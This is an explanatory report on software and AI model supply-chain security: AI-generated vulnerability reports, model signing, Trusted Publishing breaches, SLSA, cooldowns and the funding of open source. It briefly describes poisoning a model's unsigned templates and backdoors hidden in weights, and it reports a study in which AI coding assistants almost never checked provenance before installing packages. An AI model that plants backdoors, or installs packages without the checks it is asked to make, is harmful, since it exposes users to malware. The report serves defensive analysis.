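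In May, Anthropic said that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks on average to patch. At that point maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs that Anthropic had reported, so the average presumably leaves out the bugs that take longer to fix. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

Projects with paid staff do better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than 40 percent of the repairs Anthropic counts across all the open source projects it has reported to.

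The CVE records on the dashboard are for general software that AI systems also run on, such as OpenSSL, nginx and the Linux kernel. None is for an AI framework such as PyTorch, so the dashboard is of little use for estimating how many flaws AI libraries contain.

Google said in October 2025 that CodeMender, its repair agent, had contributed 72 fixes to open source projects in six months. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its Codex Security tool had scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. These figures can't be used to tell which company has done more for security, because Google counted repairs and OpenAI counted findings.

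### What Anthropic has given

At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation received $2.5 million of the donations and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The Apache Software Foundation says its share helps fund build systems, security processes and community support, among other things. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation also manage a separate $12.5 million grant from several organisations, which the Linux Foundation presents as a response to the same flood of reports.

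In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million for open source security. TNW (2026) reports that this is also in credits, for patching widely used projects, automating scans and patches, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch but not for a maintainer to review it. Of these sums, only the $4 million is clearly money that could pay for that review.

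### How a backlog grows

Unrepaired flaws can pile up quickly. If a project receives 20 valid reports a month and its maintainers have time to repair only 12, the backlog grows by eight a month and reaches 96 after a year. If the maintainers work in order of arrival, a new report would then wait eight months. The wait would pass the usual 90-day deadline in the fifth month.

Maintainers can make the backlog less dangerous by repairing the most serious flaws first, but they need ratings they can trust. If the 20 reports resembled the findings that Garrity compared, the maintainers would rate about ten of them high or critical, and they could repair all ten. Claude would rate about 18 of them high or critical, and some urgent repairs would have to wait behind others that only looked urgent.

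### How far AI-drafted patches help

A model that can find a flaw can often suggest a repair as well. Suppose each repair in the invented project takes the maintainers ten hours, with four spent writing the patch and six on triage, testing, the release and the advisory. They have 120 hours a month. A good AI draft replaces the four hours of writing with one hour of checking. A bad draft also takes an hour to check, and the maintainers still have to write the patch.

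| Invented case | Hours per repair | Repairs a month | Unrepaired after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI drafts | 10 | 12 | 96 |
| One draft in three is bad | 8.3 | 14.4 | 67 |
| All drafts are good | 7 | 17.1 | 34 |
| All drafts are good and nobody checks them | 6 | 20 | 0 |

In this example, the backlog stops growing only if the maintainers accept every draft unread. That would be reckless, because a patch can stop the reported crash but leave the same flaw open to a slightly different attack, or it can reject data the program should accept. The result depends on how the ten hours are divided, though, and AI could save more time if it also helped with triage and testing.

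AI's measured success at finding and repairing vulnerabilities varies a lot with the task and the age of the model. In *SEC-bench*, a 2025 test on real vulnerabilities, the best AI agent repaired 34 percent. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Both results come from models more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better.

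Acceptance by the people responsible for the code is a stricter test than a benchmark. In January 2024 Google described an internal experiment in which a model repaired 15 percent of one class of bugs. The engineers who owned the code accepted about 95 percent of the patches they received without discussion. The acceptance rate was so much higher than the repair rate because Google filtered out most of the bad drafts before anyone had to review them. Google's researchers also reviewed CodeMender's patches before sending them to outside projects. Volunteers who receive unfiltered drafts have to do this checking themselves.

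Anthropic said in May that customers had used Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes repairs, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is more than three times the number of open source repairs on the November dashboard. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own code, whereas open source repairs usually need a volunteer and a coordinated disclosure. The company didn't say how many proposed repairs its customers rejected or how many patches later failed. When it added a stronger model to the tool in August, a person still had to approve every patch, according to TNW.

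## Signatures and provenance records

Once a maintainer approves and releases a repair, users need a way to tell the genuine release from an attacker's. They can check whether a file has changed since someone approved it, who approved it, and which pipeline built it from which source code. Each check needs a different kind of record, and none of these records shows whether the code or model is safe to run.

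### Hashes and digital signatures

The usual hash function today is SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint, or hash, of a file. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so even a one-letter change is obvious. Nobody has publicly found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, though people have with MD5. A developer who knows the right hash can therefore confirm that her copy is exact, wherever she got it. But she can't tell from the hash who made the file, and an attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed next to it.

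Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. To sign a file, a program computes the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but making one requires the private key. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, explains that the program signs only the short hash. The signature for a 100-gigabyte model is therefore no longer than the signature for a text file.

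A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not whether that person owned the key or stole it. The developer checking the signature also needs the right public key, because an attacker can sign a malicious file with their own key.

### Signing a model

A model is a folder of files, so a signature on the weights alone leaves the rest unprotected. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard way to sign the whole folder, OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. A publisher can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the steps are:

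1. The signing program computes a hash of each file in the folder, including the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature together in a small separate file, which the publisher uploads with the model.
4. It records the signature in Rekor, a public log that anyone can read.
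5. After downloading the model, the developer runs a verification program and tells it whose signature she expects. The program computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer.

If an attacker edits one line of the chat template, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest, so verification fails. If the attacker also updates the manifest, the signature no longer matches. The attacker can sign the new manifest, but with a different identity, so the developer has to specify which signer she expects. The sample command on the slides for *The AI Odyssey*, a talk by Red Hat engineer Sharma, omits the expected signer, while the one Maruseac and colleagues give includes it.

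*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when publishers sign only some of a model's files. The attacker changes templates and settings outside the signed part, so the signature on the weights remains valid. According to the paper, signing and checking the complete folder would prevent the attack, but people rarely do this on open model hubs.

A signature covers only the version of the model folder that was signed. If a third party converts the model to lower precision, the weight files get new hashes, and the original signature can't verify the converted copy. The third party can sign that copy, but a developer who wants to use it then has to decide whether to trust the third party as well.

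### How Sigstore avoids long-lived keys

A publisher who signs with their own key has to keep it secret for years. Sigstore lets them log in instead, with an account at a company such as Google or GitHub. The signing program creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the account and expires after about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest, records the signature in the log and deletes the private key. Developers can still check the signature years later, because the log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

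A thief who breaks into the publisher's laptop the next day won't find a signing key, but one who can log in to the publisher's account can sign in the publisher's name. The publisher could notice this by watching the public log for signatures they didn't make. The log also makes the signer's email address public. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a study of Sigstore's users, found that privacy is one of the concerns limiting Sigstore's adoption.

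Build pipelines can use Sigstore too. GitHub confirms a job's repository, branch and workflow file (the file that defines the job), and the certificate contains those details instead of an email address.

### What a signature on a model is worth

OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. The files may pass through a hub, a mirror and a company's own storage on the way, and a signature lets the deploying team detect a change made at any of those points. Maruseac and colleagues add that signatures help companies trace which model they were running when something went wrong.

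A signature check also doesn't need to recognise an attack, so it detects altered weights as reliably as an altered script. No scanner can detect altered weights that reliably. If a publisher had signed its model with an identity that Hugging Face didn't control, developers could have checked a new download after the July break-in there, even without an older copy to compare.

The main objection to signing is that a signature shows where a model came from, not whether it is safe. A publisher who plants a backdoor can sign the model, and so can someone who uploads an altered copy under a lookalike name. The claim in Sharma's slides that "Signed = Trusted" is true only if the developer already has a reason to trust the signer. Developers don't know most of the accounts on a hub, and confirming which unknown account published a model doesn't help them much. Signing is therefore most useful for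 models from well-known laboratories and much less useful for a hobbyist's fine-tuned version.

### Trusted Publishing

PyPI and npm use the identity of a build pipeline to decide whether it may publish a package. A maintainer registers a repository and workflow file as the package's trusted publisher. When the pipeline runs, it gets a signed statement of its identity from GitHub and sends it to the registry. If the statement matches the registered details, the registry issues a short-lived publishing credential, as Datadog Security Labs explains for npm. The project no longer needs a stored token like the one attackers stole from LiteLLM in March.

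Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted publisher for each package, so maintainers with several release routes sometimes kept a long-lived token for the others. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that a package can now have more than one trusted publisher.

Trusted Publishing proves to the registry that an upload came from the registered pipeline, but not that the maintainers wanted the release. On 1 June 2026, attackers published versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages that contained a worm that stole credentials. They had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches of the repository, without touching the protected main branch. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm accepted the packages because it checked the workflow's filename but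 not its branch.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

Bloom Security found another weakness in npm's version. npm identified a trusted repository by its name, not by the permanent number GitHub gives it. As with abandoned accounts on Hugging Face, a stranger could register a name that a maintainer had given up, and npm would accept the stranger's pipeline. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that the flaw left more than 1,500 packages vulnerable and that attackers could have exploited it without stealing credentials. GitHub fixed it on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. The affected packages had about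 10 million downloads in total, or fewer than 7,000 each on average, so most were probably obscure.

### Attestations and SLSA levels

With Trusted Publishing alone, only the registry checks the pipeline's identity. An attestation, which is a signed record of which pipeline produced a release, lets users check it too. npm and PyPI publish attestations next to the package. Someone who uploads a package with a stolen token can't make an attestation that names the project's real pipeline.

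How far a user can rely on the record depends on the system that made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades build systems at three levels:

| Level | What it requires | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the build ran | What the publisher claims, which could be false |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform that signs the record | Which repository and pipeline the package came from |
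| Build L3 | A platform that also isolates builds from each other and from its signing keys | That one build could not have altered another or forged its record |

The Mini Shai-Hulud attack in May 2026 showed the difference between L2 and L3. SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools. They proposed a change to the project, and a badly configured job ran their code. That code put altered files in a cache, a store of files that jobs share to save time. When the genuine release job used the cache, the attackers' code ran inside that job, copied the job's proof of identity from memory and published the packages.

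The attestations on these packages were valid and named the right repository, workflow and branch. Several reports described them as SLSA Level 3, but npm's provenance only meets Level 2. Level 3 requires that a build cannot plant files in a cache that another build uses, which would have blocked this route. The SLSA project acknowledges that its standard doesn't cover the badly configured job that let the attackers in. It adds that both runs that published malware ended with an error, and that an alert for releases from failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes.

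To reach L3 on GitHub, a project currently has to use a shared workflow in place of its own, so it has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

### Inventories of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and their versions. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) also covers models and data. According to SC Media's *OWASP’s cure for a sick AI supply chain*, the security nonprofit OWASP recommends listing every model, plug-in, adapter, training file and outside package. The list can use CycloneDX, a common format that is now an international standard, ECMA-424.

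Inventories are most useful after an attack. A company with up-to-date inventories could have searched them for LiteLLM 1.107.0 on 21 October and found every affected program, including those inside old Docker images. A company without inventories would have had to inspect each system.

A reader can't tell from an inventory whether it is complete, because it records only what its author knew or a tool detected. If a model's publisher doesn't disclose the training data, or unknowingly merged in a poisoned model, the inventory will omit that information. OWASP recommends signing the inventory, which makes later changes detectable but doesn't ensure that the contents are true.

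### Which check would have exposed the LiteLLM release

In October, LiteLLM's genuine pipeline built and signed malware because an attacker had pointed it at the wrong source repository. Most of the checks described above would have approved the result:

| Check | Result for version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| Compare the file's hash with the registry's | Pass: the registry itself had the malicious file |
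| Verify the Docker image's signature | Pass: the pipeline signed it with LiteLLM's real key |
| Trusted Publishing | Pass: the upload came from the registered pipeline |
| Require SLSA Build L3 | Probably pass: the attacker changed the pipeline's instructions and didn't need to interfere with another build |
| Compare the recorded source repository with the official one | **Fail**: the record named `Berri-AI/litellm`, not `BerriAI/litellm` |
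| Rebuild the package from the official source and compare | **Fail**: the official source contained no malware |

Help Net Security reports that the container image's build record named the lookalike repository. The simplest check that would have worked was to compare that name with the real repository's name using a program, which would have caught the extra hyphen that a person might well have missed. The report describes this record only for the Docker image, so people who installed from PyPI may not have had an equivalent.

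The check would have to run outside LiteLLM's pipeline, because the attacker had enough control to rewrite the release process and could have deleted a check inside it. A registry could reject uploads from an unexpected source, or the user's installer could block their installation.

Rebuilding takes more work, but it doesn't depend on the attacker's pipeline keeping an accurate record. Two builds of the same source often differ in small ways, such as timestamps, and these differences can hide a real change. In this case the malware was in extra Python startup files, so even a rough comparison would have revealed them.

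LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* says that the project replaced its old image-signing key on 23 October and that users should trust that key's signatures only on images from before the attack. Since mid-November, LiteLLM has used Sigstore's short-lived keys. A valid signature now proves that the release workflow in the `BerriAI/project-releaser` repository signed the image, but the signer's name doesn't include the source repository. If an attacker repointed the pipeline again, a check of the signer alone would probably still pass.

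### How many publishers sign

Santos-Grueiro found signed provenance on 51.4 percent of popular npm packages and 25.9 percent of randomly chosen ones. On PyPI, 40 percent of the sampled packages had an attestation on at least one release. These figures overstate the rates for the registries as a whole, because the study included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. Such signatures were much rarer on RubyGems, the Ruby registry, where 5.9 percent of the sampled releases had them, and on Maven Central, the main Java registry, where 0.1 percent did.

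There seems to be no comparable count for models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that Nvidia signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS specification, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. Both catalogues are much smaller than Hugging Face.

### How many users verify

Nobody appears to have measured what share of users check signatures or attestations. Indirect evidence suggests it is very small. For models, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that checking signatures at download is still a manual step, even for Nvidia's signed catalogue. One exception is a Sigstore tool, included in a Red Hat product, that can check a model automatically before a server loads it.

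Difficulty is part of the reason. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) looked at problems people reported with five signing systems and found that verification was among the most common sources of trouble.

AI coding assistants rarely check signatures or provenance records. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) gave assistants packages with different kinds of evidence and ran 192 trials for each kind. The assistants verified an attestation in four trials, an SBOM in one and a signed release in none. All five checks were by one model, Claude Sonnet. When a package had every kind of evidence, no assistant checked any of it.

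A few installers can check provenance automatically. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, can be set to refuse a release if an earlier one had stronger evidence of where it came from. If a project has always published with provenance and a new version lacks it, someone may have uploaded that version with a stolen token. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that use this setting.

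The pnpm setting causes few problems with popular packages but doesn't catch many attacks. It blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Santos-Grueiro then applied the same rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 past attacks, and it flagged 17. It missed LiteLLM's March releases because LiteLLM had no earlier attestations to compare them with. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding their own provenance, because pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not whether it names the right repository.

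Checking the signer's full identity would be stricter, but it raises too many alarms. Among packages with at least two releases signed through Sigstore, 75.8 percent changed signing identity at some point, mostly because the identity includes a branch or version label. Ignoring that label reduces the share to 13.9 percent, but would also hide the temporary branches that revealed the attack on Red Hat's packages. Santos-Grueiro recommends that the installer accept any version label but still check branch names when a project signs from its maintenance branches.

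## Delaying, pinning and quarantining new releases

A malicious release of a popular package usually stays on the registry for only a few hours, as LiteLLM's did. Developers can avoid most such releases by waiting longer than that before installing a new version, and the registry can shorten the exposure by acting quickly on reports. Both defences work even when the release has a valid signature.

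### Lock files

A lock file lists every package that a program needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies. The installer downloads only the listed versions and stops if a file's hash doesn't match the one in the lock file. A developer who had locked LiteLLM on 23 March 2026 would have kept getting the same clean files during the next day's attack.

Pinning only the packages a developer names herself is less safe than using a lock file, which fixes the versions of their dependencies too. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a study of npm, points out that developers usually can't control which versions their dependencies request in turn. Many people, for example, have LiteLLM only because another package depends on it.

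The hashes matter as well, because one release can contain several files, such as the source code and "wheels", which are ready-built copies for particular versions of Python. The common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, and PyPI warns that its output isn't a lock file. Since 2015, PyPI has not accepted previously used file names (Stufft, 2015, *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*). An attacker with a stolen token therefore couldn't replace a file in an old release, but could add a malicious wheel to it. Installers generally prefer wheels to source code, so someone who had pinned only the version number might have received the new file, whereas pinning the hash as well would have produced an error.

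PyPI mostly closed this gap in July 2026 by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, though attackers can still add files during the first 14 days. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that nobody is known to have exploited the gap, probably because attackers hadn't noticed it. The idea had stalled in 2024 because some projects add wheels to old releases when a new version of Python comes out. After the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks, PyPI's staff checked how common this was and found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Those projects now have to publish a new version instead.

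A lock file doesn't protect against a malicious release when a developer updates the file. If she had updated it at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, it would have recorded the malicious version, and every machine using the file would have tried to install that version. If she never updates it, she keeps every vulnerability in the old versions.

### How many installs took the newest version

The March attack gives a rough measure of how often people install LiteLLM without a lock file. According to PyPI, LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. At PyPI's figure of 1,700 a minute, one would expect about 258,000 installs in the 152 minutes before the quarantine. The malicious versions were downloaded 119,000 times, which is 46 percent of that. The two ends of the weekly range give 53 and 39 percent, close to PyPI's estimate of 40 to 50 percent.

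The real share was probably somewhat lower, because the attack took place on a Tuesday, when build servers are likely to be busier than average, and some of the downloads came from people studying the malware. But LiteLLM's users aren't unusual in updating quickly. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

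### Waiting before installing

A cooldown is a setting that makes an installer ignore recent releases. PyPI's index lists each file's upload time, so an installer with a three-day cooldown skips everything uploaded in the last three days and picks the newest remaining version.

The first malicious version of LiteLLM went up at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked it until 10:39 on 27 March. PyPI quarantined it more than 69 hours before then. If everyone had used the cooldown, hardly anyone would have installed the malware by accident. If the people responsible for half of the downloads had used it, about 60,000 downloads would still have happened. A one-day cooldown would have worked just as well. Either cooldown would also have blocked the malicious telnyx release and October's LiteLLM package, but not October's Docker images, because the cooldown settings in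 pip and uv don't cover Docker images.

William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, looked at ten well-known attacks and found that eight were caught in less than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and finds that malicious versions of popular packages tend to disappear within hours. Both reviews include only attacks that were discovered, so they probably overstate how well cooldowns work. The XZ Utils backdoor was public for about five weeks before anyone caught it, so a three-day wait would not have stopped it.

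Nesbitt lists the waits that different tools offer, and blog.stephane-robert.info's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code* adds the figure for pnpm. Two tools in the table, GitHub's Dependabot and Snyk's tool, propose updates to a project instead of installing them.

| Tool | Wait | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| pip, uv and Poetry (Python) | The user chooses | No |
| npm | The user chooses | No |
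| pnpm 11 | 24 hours | Yes |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Yes |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days | Yes, and users can't change it |
| Automatic updates of extensions in VS Code, a code editor | 2 hours | Yes |

The defaults matter because few people turn on a cooldown themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects with a Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, only 135 (9 percent) had used Dependabot's cooldown, which was then optional. Of the 75 that did so purely for security, 43 were responding to an automated checker that had flagged the missing setting. None of the 135 had dropped it completely. In July, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default, so projects now get the delay even if their maintainers don't know the setting exists.

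Dependabot delays only the updates it proposes. A developer who types an install command still gets the newest version unless her installer has its own cooldown. PyPI therefore recommends setting a cooldown for the whole machine, so that it also applies outside any project.

### Delayed repairs

A cooldown also delays repairs. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says that Dependabot still proposes security fixes immediately. But it can recognise a fix only after someone has published an advisory about the flaw. If maintainers release a repair on Monday and the advisory on Wednesday, Dependabot won't treat the repair as urgent until Wednesday, although attackers can start studying it on Monday.

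Installers are less consistent. Users of pip and uv have to override the wait by hand. npm added a warning for when the wait blocks a security fix. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically if the version in the lock file has an advisory. Attackers could also abuse an exemption. Commenters on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) noted that anyone can report a CVE, so an attacker might try to pass malware off as an urgent fix. One of them replied that a CVE would draw attention to the release, which an attacker wouldn't want.

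For most projects, a three-day wait makes little difference. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) found that Java packages took a median of 151 days to adopt a fix that was already available. Much of that time passes before anyone suggests the update. In the largest group of cases in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), a median of 105 days passed between the flaw's publication and the first proposal or discussion of an update, and the projects then made the change within a day. But someone running an exposed server with a flaw like Langflow's should install the fix the same day, even during a cooldown.

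### Reports and quarantine

How long a cooldown needs to be depends on how fast the registry reacts to malware. Until August 2024, PyPI staff's main response was to delete the whole project, which is almost irreversible, so they had to be sure the project was malicious. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes how staff can now hide a project from the index that installers use and stop its owner from changing it, then restore it if the report was wrong. Quarantine is stricter than "yanking", PyPI's older way to withdraw a faulty release, because people can still install a yanked version. By the end of 2024, staff had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one.

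The 2024 design quarantines a whole project rather than a single release. This works for most malware, which comes in projects created to distribute it. But quarantining an established project such as LiteLLM also blocks its clean versions, so new installs of anything that depends on it fail until staff lift the quarantine. A false alarm could do a lot of damage. PyPI's early plan for automatic quarantine required reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user, so nobody could take a rival's project offline just by opening several accounts and filing false reports.

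Automatic quarantine isn't necessarily faster than a person. PyPI's automatic system quarantined telnyx 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, whereas a person quarantined LiteLLM after 1 hour and 12 minutes. LiteLLM had 13 user reports, which PyPI says sped up its review. According to Hopper (2026), PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66 percent within four hours and 92 percent within a day. The other 8 percent, at least 160 reports, took more than a day, which is a reason to prefer a three-day cooldown to a one-day one. These times start at the report, so the malware had been available for longer.

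### If everybody waited

Cal Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns work only because other people install the malware first and suffer for it. If everyone waited three days, there would be no early victims to raise the alarm, and the malware might reach everyone on the third day.

Woodruff replies that cooldown users rely on security companies, which scan new releases and have a commercial reason to find malware first. Scanning at that scale is possible. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested its detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, with only two false alarms a day for a person to check. The October attack on LiteLLM also supports Woodruff, if several firms did spot it within six minutes.

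It is less clear who caught the LiteLLM malware in March. In a forum thread about Paterson's essay, Woodruff wrote that scanning companies had caught it and that nobody needed to become a victim for this to happen. But Callum McMahon raised the alarm because the malware had disrupted his own computer. Scanners may well have found it independently, and some of PyPI's 13 reports may have come from researchers.

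If everyone waited, detection would probably take longer in some cases, but malware would outlast a three-day cooldown only if detection took more than ten times as long as it did in March. The objection is stronger for malware that scanners miss and people notice only through its effects, like the XZ backdoor. An attacker could also write malware that does nothing for the first week. A scanner might still recognise the code, but early users would have nothing to report. Woodruff also thinks it is unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, since some people will always want the newest version.

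### Holding releases at the registry

Paterson proposes that the registry hold each new release in a queue for a few days, so that scanners and volunteers can examine it before anyone else can install it. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they move from its "unstable" to its "testing" collection. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. The registry could also notify a package's maintainers of each upload. With a queue and notifications in place, LiteLLM's staff would have learned in March of two releases they hadn't made and would have had days to stop them.

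Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks it would be hard to introduce now that developers are used to instant publication. Urgent fixes would need a way to skip the queue. A developer who maintains several packages that depend on each other might have to wait for each one in turn. Brockmeier reported that PyPI had announced no plans for a queue as of April 2026.

npm has introduced something similar without a fixed wait. Since May 2026, maintainers have been able to send a release to a holding area, where one of them must approve it with two-factor authentication before anyone can install it, according to The Hacker News' *npm adds 2FA gated publishing* (2026). In September, GitHub added that they can approve it only after a malware scan has finished. A thief with just a publishing token couldn't get a release through this process. However, the approval is useful only if the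 maintainer checks what is in the release.

npm also made bad releases less dangerous to install. Packages can include scripts that run during installation, before the developer has used the package at all. npm 12, released in July 2026, no longer runs these scripts for dependencies unless the project allows them, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains. Malware in the package's main code still runs when a program loads it.

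### Pinning and delaying models

Developers can pin a model much as they pin a package. A model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, which records each saved state of its files as a commit. Each commit has a 40-character identifier computed from its contents and history. The Transformers library downloads the latest commit by default. If a developer puts an identifier in the `revision` setting, she gets the files from that commit, even if someone uploads newer ones later. The setting also accepts a branch name or version label, but these are weaker pins because anyone who controls the repository can point them at different files, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's labels.

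The pin covers everything in the repository, including the chat template and any Python script. Some models load their script from a second repository, which the developer has to pin separately with `code_revision`. If a stranger registers an abandoned account name and uploads a different model, a pinned download fails instead of fetching it.

A pinned version may still be harmful, and the pin doesn't guarantee that a mirror or cache supplies the right files. To detect wrong files, a team can record the SHA-256 hash of each file and check it before loading the model, as a package installer does with the hashes in a lock file. There seems to be no widely used lock file for models. Teams should also keep their own copy of the model, because a publisher can delete the original.

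Models don't seem to have a standard cooldown either. A developer can choose an older commit, but Git lets people set a commit's date, so an attacker could make a new one look old. Nesbitt describes a related problem with Dependabot's cooldown for build-pipeline tools. The cooldown uses the commit's date, so code committed 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. A cooldown for models would need the hub's own record of when the files arrived. It could give scanners time to find a malicious pickle file, but three days would rarely be enough to discover a backdoor in the weights.

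Users can report a model to Hugging Face, whose staff can remove it. Many of the warnings from the hub's scanners are false alarms, so blocking every flagged file would be a mistake for now. A rule like PyPI's, which requires reports from people with a good record, would be less risky.

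## Why open source security is underfunded

Someone has to scan packages, answer security reports and write fixes, but most people who benefit don't pay for that work. Economists call a fix to open source software a public good because one firm's use of it leaves no less for others, and the licence lets people use it whether or not they paid.

### Who pays for a repair

Suppose *n* firms use a library with a flaw. Repairing the flaw would cost *c* and spare firm *i* losses worth *bᵢ*. Firm *i* will pay for the repair by itself only if *bᵢ > c*. Society gains from the repair if *b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c*. When the total benefit exceeds *c* but no single firm's benefit does, the repair is worth making even though no firm has a reason to pay for it alone.

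Suppose 1,000 firms use the library, the repair costs $20,000, and each firm would gain $100 from it. Together they would gain $100,000, or $80,000 more than the repair costs, but a firm that paid for it alone would lose $19,900. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $20 and come out $80 ahead. Even then, a firm that expects the others to pay can keep its $20 and still get the repair.

Suppose a cloud company with $30,000 at stake also uses the library. It will pay for the whole repair, and the other 1,000 firms will get it for nothing. This is probably one reason large companies pay for some open source security. But if the repair cost $40,000, the cloud company would not pay either, although the total benefit would be $130,000.

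Firms can also each fix the problem in their own products, but that costs far more in total than one central repair. Business Standard's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* reports an estimate by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat for a hypothetical flaw in a Java tool. If developers had to deal with it separately in 285,000 applications, the work would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or 20 hours and $2,500 per application. At the same hourly rate, a central repair that took 200 hours would cost $25,000, ten times what any one application's owner could save. The repair wouldn't save the full $712.5 million, because each owner would still have to test and install it.

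In a report on Europe, the Linux Foundation (2025) found that 42 percent of organisations actively contribute to the open source projects they depend on, while 30 percent use open source without contributing.

AI-generated vulnerability reports take little effort to send but a lot of maintainers' time to review. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) therefore proposes judging AI-assisted bug-finding by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, instead of the number of possible flaws found per dollar. By that measure, a company that sends one tested patch may do more good than a company that sends fifty unchecked findings.

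### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The economist Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, examined how the problem changes with the way people's efforts combine. In his model, participant *i* puts in effort *xᵢ* at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit and gains *vᵢ* if the system works. The probability *P* that it works depends on *F*, the combined effort, and each extra unit of *F* helps less than the one before. Each participant maximises

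*P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ*

and ignores what the others would gain. *F* can be the sum of everyone's efforts, the smallest effort or the largest.

Searching for bugs mostly fits the total-effort case, where *F* is the sum, because an extra hour of searching helps no matter who does it. Suppose an hour costs $100 and each of 1,000 firms would lose $10,000 in an attack. A firm acting alone stops paying when another hour would improve the chance of staying safe by less than one percentage point, since one percent of $10,000 is $100. Together, the firms have $10 million at stake, so they would gain from continuing until another hour added only 0.001 percentage points. Having more firms makes more searching worthwhile for the group, but it gives no individual firm a reason to pay for more.

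If the firms differ, Varian finds that the one with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the work. Another firm or person might be able to do it for less. For example, a bank with a lot to lose might hire consultants at $300 an hour to examine a library that its maintainer could check for $100 an hour. Money for bug-finding should therefore go to whoever can do the work most cheaply, often someone who already knows the code.

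However, repairs already lag far behind reports, so an extra dollar probably does more good now if it pays for triage and repair.

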